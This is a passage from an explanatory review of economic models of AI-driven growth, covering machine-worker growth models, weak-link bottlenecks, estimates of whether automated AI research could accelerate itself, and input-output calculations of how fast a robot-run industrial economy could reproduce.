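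| Case | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
| The same, with some jobs only people can do (weight 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| The same as row two, with all weights a fifth higher | About 150% | Under 6 months |
| The same as row two, with computer prices halving every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| The same as row two, with constant computer prices | 4.3% | 16 years |

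With constant computer prices, an economy of machine workers grows no faster than the old one. The three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Growth by copying therefore slows to a stop unless something outside the model sustains it, in this case the falling price of computers. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his estimate conservative. The formula at the start of this section doesn't have this limit, because it assumes that doubling every input doubles output.

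Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Reducing the weight of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating and could not reach a steady rate. A model this sensitive can't give a reliable growth rate, and he went back to fixed rates of progress for the rest of the paper.

### Three later treatments

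Machines have been taking over work for two centuries without speeding up growth in the richest countries, and any model of machine workers has to be compatible with that. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) explains it with William Baumol's "cost disease." As machines make some things cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever is still expensive, such as nursing. Automating more tasks raises the share spent on what machines make, and the two effects can roughly cancel out. The abstract on Jones's page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." But the chapter also includes cases in which growth explodes because machines take over both production and research.

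Davidson's 2021 report focused on those cases, in which machine workers play the role that population growth once played. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

Their own 2023 review gives the conditions for acceleration more exactly. Acceleration depends partly on the returns to research, which are the number of times a technology doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles once. They take a figure of 0.32 for the US economy from earlier work. Growth accelerates if the returns to research and the returns to physical inputs add up to more than one, so doubling all the physical inputs must produce more than 0.68 of a doubling in output. Hanson's conservative weights add up to 0.77, so even his economy would accelerate if it could turn output into research with the same returns.

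Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% without any improvement in technology. They assume that running a mind takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, their central estimate for the human brain, and put the cost of a machine worker at $15,000. At that price, an economy needs to save only about 20% of its output to grow this fast, if equipment wears out slowly. In the earlier formula, this implies a capital-output ratio of about two-thirds.

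The result depends heavily on the cost of a worker. The same economy grows by about 6% a year if a worker costs ten times as much, as their high estimate of the brain's computing needs implies. Their figure also leaves out robot bodies. If each worker needed one costing $100,000, about the price of an industrial welding robot, the required saving rate would be 83%.

The $15,000 figure is also wrong, because the model needs the price of a machine worker and this is the cost of running one for a year. At the prices they use, buying the chips and powering them for their assumed three-year life would cost about $37,500, which raises the required saving rate to 38%. They expect computing prices to halve every two and a half years, so about three years of progress would offset the error. Still, anyone repeating the calculation should check whether a figure is a purchase price or a yearly cost.

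Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that adding workers may only produce more of the same goods. If the population doubled, output might double without making anyone richer. In their scenario, however, the human population stays about the same size, so each person has to consume far more. They answer that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people would increase output enormously without requiring new products. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

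### How far a few unautomated tasks hold output back

All these fast-growth results assume that machines can do nearly everything. In a simple model of how much the exceptions matter, output requires many equally important tasks, and a fixed supply of workers is spread evenly among them. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When s is close to zero, total output is limited to roughly the output of the scarcest task. For any s below one, even an unlimited amount of one task leaves total output finite.

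The usual formula raises the input to each task to the power (s − 1)/s, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power s/(s − 1). If s is below one, the first power is negative, so a task with unlimited input contributes nothing to the sum. Now let machines do a share a of the tasks without limit. Only the other tasks still count, so the sum shrinks to 1 − a of its former size, which multiplies output by (1 − a)^(−s/(1 − s)). The displaced workers then move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − a) times as much labor as before. Multiplying the two effects gives the most by which output can rise:

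(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

| Elasticity | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 18 times | 320 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These are one-off increases in output, so a tenfold increase means average growth of 30% a year or more only if it happens within about nine years. Automating the last tasks multiplies output by far more than automating the first. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 100. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that steady progress in automation would produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end.

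The bound assumes that machines can do an unlimited amount of the work in their tasks. If they never supplied more than ten times the old input, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers.

It also assumes that displaced workers find other work. If they can't, the figures in the three columns have to be divided by 2, 10 and 100. Some strikingly small estimates leave this movement out. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs by taking over cognitive work. That figure matches an elasticity of 0.2 with nobody changing jobs. If everyone who lost a desk job became equally useful elsewhere, the same assumptions would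 give a rise of about 140%. The actual rise would presumably be somewhere in between, since few accountants could work as electricians next month but many could learn.

Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu use a study that puts it between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labor in the United States. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set it at 0.3 for tasks. They argue that figures for capital and labor are too high for this purpose because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% in 2000 to about 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. This is consistent with an elasticity below one but doesn't show how far below.

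### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of model to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines when that becomes as cheap as employing people. The gain therefore comes entirely after the switch, because machines keep improving at the task while people improve very little. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Productivity (output growth beyond what extra capital and labor explain) rose by 1.2% a year. If firms had automated no tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that rise would have been lost, even with the same improvement in machines.

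The weakest part of the measurement is the share of tasks that firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The broad story about automation is plausible, but the numbers aren't robust. If the true pace was half that, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

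The model then projects growth forward, with automation and research speeding each other up. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk from May, has newer projections than the paper's March 2026 version. In the talk, if automation continues as it has since 1950, growth per person rises from 2% to only about 3% by 2080, and incomes in 2060 are about 15% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones and Tonetti had put that gain at 19% in January and 13% in March.

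The second projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2050, incomes are 23.5 times what they would have been at 2% growth, which implies that growth passes 30% sometime in the 2040s. Jones describes this as an explosion that happens slowly. The simulation starts in 2020, so its dates are better read as years since machines began improving this fast. If that began in 2026, growth would reach 13% in 2046.

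In the central case of the cautious projection's March version, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but this takes more than a century. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. The three cases look almost the same for the next 75 years.

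### The assumption that divides the two camps

Economists who expect slow growth and those who expect explosive growth mostly agree on the equations, but disagree about how quickly machines will take over the last tasks that need people, and whether some tasks will still need people.

In the weak-link formula, if machines can already do their own tasks without limit, output growth depends on how fast the share of human tasks shrinks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical pace. The figure is 12% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 23% with an elasticity near zero. The required pace varies by only a factor of two over this range, though economists argue a good deal about the elasticity.

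Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a related point in reply to Jones, arguing that once people are no longer among the weak links, it doesn't matter how badly a shortage of people would hold back an economy. The post predicts general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, but allows that energy and other physical inputs may still hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think people will probably be needed for several more decades for tasks such as looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class.

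This account explains well where the two sides differ, but it depends almost entirely on the robot forecast. Bayesian Investor bases that forecast largely on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, and expects physical tasks to follow the same pattern. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years to develop since a desert race in 2005.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. Companies in the model can't direct research at the tasks that hold them back most, though they would have good reason to, and AI doesn't make research more productive. Full automation would come sooner if the model included either effect. Coey also suggests adding digital workers that investment can multiply. But capital can already replace people in the model, so a digital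 worker is in effect capital that is good at more tasks. Adding digital workers would change the result only by changing how soon machines can do the hardest tasks. Whether AI research can speed itself up is a separate question, and a model with a single stock of ideas can't be used to answer it.

People may also keep some tasks for themselves even when machines could do them. A law requiring a doctor to approve every treatment has the same effect in these models as a machine that can't practice medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which AI is so unreliable that people have to keep a quarter of all tasks. With an elasticity of one-third, output could then rise at most eightfold, and they think it quite plausible that explosive growth would not happen. They doubt that regulation alone could prevent such growth for decades, because anyone who didn't go along with it would gain so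 much. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

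## Testing whether AI research can speed itself up

A third method leaves out most of the economy and tests whether each improvement in AI supplies more than enough research to find the next one. If it does, AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips or new human researchers, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

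### The returns to research

For software, the returns to research (r) are the number of times quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Quality means the amount of useful work a fixed set of chips can do. If a program comes to need half as much computing, its quality has doubled, because the same chips can run twice as many copies.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality. To double quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are also twice as many researchers to do it. The time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is therefore

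2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is one, the extra researchers just make up for the extra work, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
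| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 14.3 months | 24 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

The formula reaches infinity after 3.4 years if r is 2, and after 9.2 years if r is 1.2. It never reaches infinity if r is 0.8, but software still becomes a thousand times better within 25 years. Progress can also be slow just above the threshold. If r is 1.07, ten doublings take 8.2 years, not much less than the ten years they would take under steady exponential growth. Doubling times also shrink or grow more slowly if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.

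Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, did this for several fields and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their range for r is 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other published estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above one. All of these estimates are well above the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the US economy.

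An estimate of r already allows for the common objection that ideas get harder to find, since it measures how much harder each doubling has been than the last. The objection is stronger against the assumption that r will stay the same. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once. Cunningham and colleagues add that if a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can only double. And if two necessary processes each use half of the computing, nearly eliminating the computing used by one only halves the total. If AI were good at improving one process but not the other, progress would speed up and then stall.

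### Capability and efficiency

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work a unit of computing can do on those tasks.

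A software intelligence explosion needs AI that can do more kinds of research tasks and software that gets more work from the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of a million more. If AI can do only half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the weak-link bound limits the laboratory to the output of about 590 researchers. Now suppose AI can do every task, but the chips can do the work of only 900 people. The laboratory then has the output of 1,000 researchers, and extending AI to more kinds of work would only spread the same computing more thinly. Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and because both are needed, the lower return determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

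For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies, which gives 1.07. (These are continuous rates, and 0.86 means that staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year.)

For capability, the starting point is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses to compare models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that the share of research work only humans can do shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The capability return is then

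(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding. To see how uncertain the results were, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

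The capability estimate has weak points too. The 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and including tasks over one hour reduces it to 0.52. Nobody has measured the elasticity between research tasks, so the 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. But with either number at the bottom of its range, the capability return is still about 1.4, and it falls below one only if several inputs are unfavorable together.

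### Why the efficiency data matter most

Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. The 0.92 figure is an average of four estimates, and the last column shows the return that each would give by itself.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency return |
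|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score, after allowing for better chips | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The cost of running models is the right thing to measure, because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. But that estimate covers only freely available models over about a year and a half. The most troubling result, in the last row, comes from a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing, so much of that progress might stop if the number of chips stopped growing. However, Cunningham and colleagues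 suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more computing each year, and that they might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

Leaving out the last row would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.26. In the simulations, 95% of the efficiency rates lie between 0.42 and 2.02, which leaves practically no chance that the estimate of 0.09 is correct, even though it helped set the average. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the simulated range.

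### Experiments need chips and time

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers, but not the computing for training new models or running experiments. This is a large omission. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

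A simple extension assumes that two-thirds of research spending goes to experimental computing and one-third to researchers, and that these shares stay constant. If better software provides more researchers but no more experiments, doubling its quality multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 3. If better software also reduces the computing needed for each experiment in the same proportion, the threshold returns to 1.

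Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This is a good argument for experiments that researchers can run on a small scale. It is weaker for ideas that have to be tested on a model as large as the best existing ones, because those models have kept growing. Estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing vary widely. One study that Tadepalli cites puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58 when it counts all research computing, and at about zero when it counts only experiments at the largest scale.

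The choice of which research inputs to count can change the result. Counting experimental computing raises the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Anyone using a published value of r should check which inputs it includes.

Training a new model from scratch also takes months. In the earlier table, the fifth doubling at r = 2 takes three months. If each doubling needed a three-month training run, progress would stop accelerating at that point. Developers could use more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs, but they couldn't use the same gain to train a more capable model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research is fast enough. It also finds that if organizations share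 their improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no single organization's research would accelerate on its own.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Unlike Tadepalli, who asks where current trends eventually lead, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They also put the return to research at one, so research effort has to grow 2.7-fold after such a gain to keep progress from slowing. Each point gained on the index must therefore add about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

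The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, and AI had made no difference at the start, each point would have raised their productivity by only 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But the effect of each point is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

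### A direct test of research skill

One way around a shortage of computing power for experiments is to choose experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models do this. They tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, with at least two experts attempting each task. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. They compared the models with the best expert on each task.

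The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the experts needed 23 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model would typically have needed ten. An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

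Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. One likely reason for the difference is that progress slows late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner without getting far beyond it. Faster progress toward a known standard helps the feedback loop, since it has the same effect as more computing power for experiments, but it doesn't show that models are finding much better solutions.

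The models also didn't have any deeply new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either. The tasks may have mainly rewarded skillful use of known methods, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI can make major discoveries.

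TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, or manage the large experiments that leading companies run on many chips at once. Every task had a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, but with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

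They then combined their results with the condition from Cunningham and colleagues. At the recent pace, better choice of experiments adds about 15.1% to effective experimental computing for each point on the capabilities index. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15.4%, so this effect alone would almost be enough if all research spending went to AI-directed experiments. Adding the work of AI researchers could push the total over the threshold. But this assumes that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, and experiments took more than about 30%, the acceleration could not sustain itself. The calculation also assumes that skill on small, clearly scored tasks improves as fast as skill in leading laboratories, which nobody has tested.

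Even if AI research does speed itself up, the gains might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at mathematics, improving algorithms and other work that is easy to check, but improve more slowly at everything else. AI software could then advance very quickly without a similar rise in economic growth.

### Feedback between sectors

Better AI can also design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these links together. In their model, growth accelerates if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could accelerate by itself.

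For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.6% and the pace of chip progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.6% and the pace of software progress by 0.5%. If only software improves, its pace rises by 0.6% for each 1% gain, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise. With more sectors, the test for rising growth rates is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is greater than one.

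This makes the requirements for explosive growth seem low. In an article about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would make growth accelerate without limit, while automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished much less than those of other sectors. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

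These results depend on how well one task can substitute for another. The calculations set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so enough automated work can always make up for a shortage of human work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the weak-link bound implies that automating 13% of tasks could raise output by at most about a third, if nothing else changed. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important and show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but their six-year simulation leaves the bottlenecks out. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. Both the 13% and the six years come from the most favorable assumption about bottlenecks, so the result is best read as a demonstration that feedback between sectors can matter a great deal.

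In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought roughly estimates the chance that separate feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for making more chips.

### Doubts about the standard growth model

All these calculations assume that research gets harder as technology advances. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell worries that people who study advanced AI have relied too much on this assumption. Research effort has grown enormously over the past century while economic growth has stayed steady. This could be because research has become harder, or because a larger population develops more kinds of products, so that the number of researchers working on each one stays about the same. Studies of individual products do find that progress needs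 more and more researchers, but companies may replace a product with a new one when it becomes too hard to improve.

Trammell thinks rising difficulty explains most of the decline in research productivity. He also found that nearly all versions of the rival theory have the strange implication that an economy could grow almost infinitely fast by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products.

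One way to avoid this is to assume a limit to how fast anyone can improve a single product. It seems plausible that no research team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. After full automation, growth would still accelerate, because robots could build more robots while improving their own designs. But it might do so quite slowly, and it would never become infinite at a finite date. The other possibility, which Trammell finds much less plausible, is that companies have wasted most of their research on trivial variety. In that case, automated researchers might speed up growth dramatically just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers generations ago. So if part of the rival theory is true, a value of r estimated from the past could be misleading in either direction.

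### How much room for improvement is left

Even if r is well above one, progress must eventually slow as technology approaches its limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate these limits in a Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They express all improvements as increases in effective computing, so software that learns equally well with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain.

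| Source of improvement | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10 trillion times | 43 |
| Chips of the current kind | About 200 times | 8 |
| Chips near a thermodynamic limit (including the row above) | About 3 million times | 22 |
| Number of chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 300,000 times | 18 |

The software estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs as a person grows up and learns. Made in early 2025, it assumed that training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many. It then multiplied that gap by between ten thousand and a trillion, because software might learn more efficiently than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, for example, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The resulting limit on efficiency gains ranges from a factor of a billion to 100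 quadrillion, with a midpoint of 10 trillion. Most of this estimate is informed guesswork, and it covers the computation needed to train models. Tadepalli's efficiency return depends on the computation needed to run them, which could have a different limit.

The time needed to reach the limits of software improvement depends mostly on r. If the first doubling took a year, the formula gives 3.4 years at r = 2, about nine years at r = 1.2, 43 years at r = 1, and about 9,400 years at r = 0.8. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines uncertainty about r and the limits with uncertainty about how much AI would speed up research at first. It finds about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year.

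The fastest of these cases can't be taken literally. At r = 2, the 43rd doubling would take 15 seconds, which is too short to run a useful experiment or train a new model. The time needed for experiments and training would limit the pace long before software reached its ceiling.

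## How fast factories, robots and power systems could reproduce themselves

However good AI software becomes, the chips and power stations it runs on still have to be built. A fourth method estimates the pace of change from the physical requirements of production. It takes the steel, machinery and electricity that go into a steel mill, a machine factory and a power station, and calculates how soon a complete set of these facilities could build a second set. The method needs no historical trend or theory of invention, but it assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production, including physical ones.

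### The Von Neumann growth rate

A simplified economy run by robots might have only two kinds of plant, steel mills and machine works. In one year, each machine works uses the steel from one mill to make the equipment for one new plant of either kind. With 100 mills and 100 machine works, the economy can build 100 new plants in the first year. If it builds 50 of each, it will have 150 of each and can build 150 new plants the next year. If it keeps dividing new plants equally between the two kinds, it grows by 50% a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

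The 50% is this economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can keep reproducing its capital when it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann's general method is to scale each production process so that the output of every good is at least some multiple of its input, and to make that multiple as large as possible. According to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), an economy shrinks if its highest multiple is below one. In the example the multiple is 1.5, or 1.4 if a tenth of all plants wear out each year.

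An economy can reach this rate only with the right mix of plants. The next table starts with 200 plants again, but 180 of them are mills.

| End of year | Steel mills | Machine works | All plants | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 | 20 | 200 | |
| 1 | 180 | 40 | 220 | 10% |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 18% |
| 3 | 180 | 160 | 340 | 31% |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 47% |
| 5 | 375 | 375 | 750 | 50% |

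For three years the best plan is to build only machine works. Steel capacity therefore takes almost five years to double the first time, and 1.7 years to double again. Economists have proved "turnpike theorems" about this pattern, named after the driver who goes out of the way to join a fast road. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the best path for an economy generally matches the path of fastest expansion after an initial period of adjustment.

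### What the US accounts imply

Real economies have hundreds of industries, but governments already collect most of the necessary data. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US tables for 2017 in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined 398 sectors with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. The calculation looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

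x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of outputs. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment it has to hold. The last term is the new equipment that the economy needs in order to grow at rate g. Nothing is left over for consumers.

Machines also have to replace the workers. Binder assumes a robot body costing $30,000 that works around the clock. At $30 an hour it would do $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For the robot's control, and for all office work, he uses the same figure for the human brain as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with its share of the data center costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. (He puts its payback time at about a week, but at the $70,000 a year his model allows for each worker, it is about two and a half weeks.)

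Six weeks is how long a robot could take to earn its price, not the doubling time of a robot economy. The robot can do this only if someone else already owns the factory that made it, the mine that supplied the copper and the power station that keeps it running. A growing economy has to copy all of these too, and robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

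The table shows his continuous growth rates as he adds requirements one by one. "Emergency" means running every plant day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Emergency | Doubling time, emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
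| Twice as much capital for mining and drilling | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

Input-output tables for other rich countries give similar results. All these figures describe physical output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026), an article that summarizes the series, does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything.

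The third row probably understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. He intends the row to cover both poorer ores and a switch to cleaner energy. But when he modeled an all-electric economy directly, growth at emergency hours fell from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels, even at the costs he expects for 2030. Such an economy would take about a year and a half to double, without allowing for delays or consumption. The solar version also has only four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is not enough.

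### Computing and the supply of chips

Binder writes in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much. But in his own earlier table, a tenfold rise cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. A rise that large is quite possible, since the estimate he uses for the brain's computing needs has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

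Chips may also be harder to produce in quantity than their price suggests. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone with more than three years' experience of installing AI in chip factories, estimates that even if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, annual growth in chip output would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%, and for the most advanced chips from 14% to between 17% and 18%. Lithography machines, which print the circuits, have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Engineers must also run real wafers through thousands of steps to find the causes of defects, however well an AI analyzes the results.

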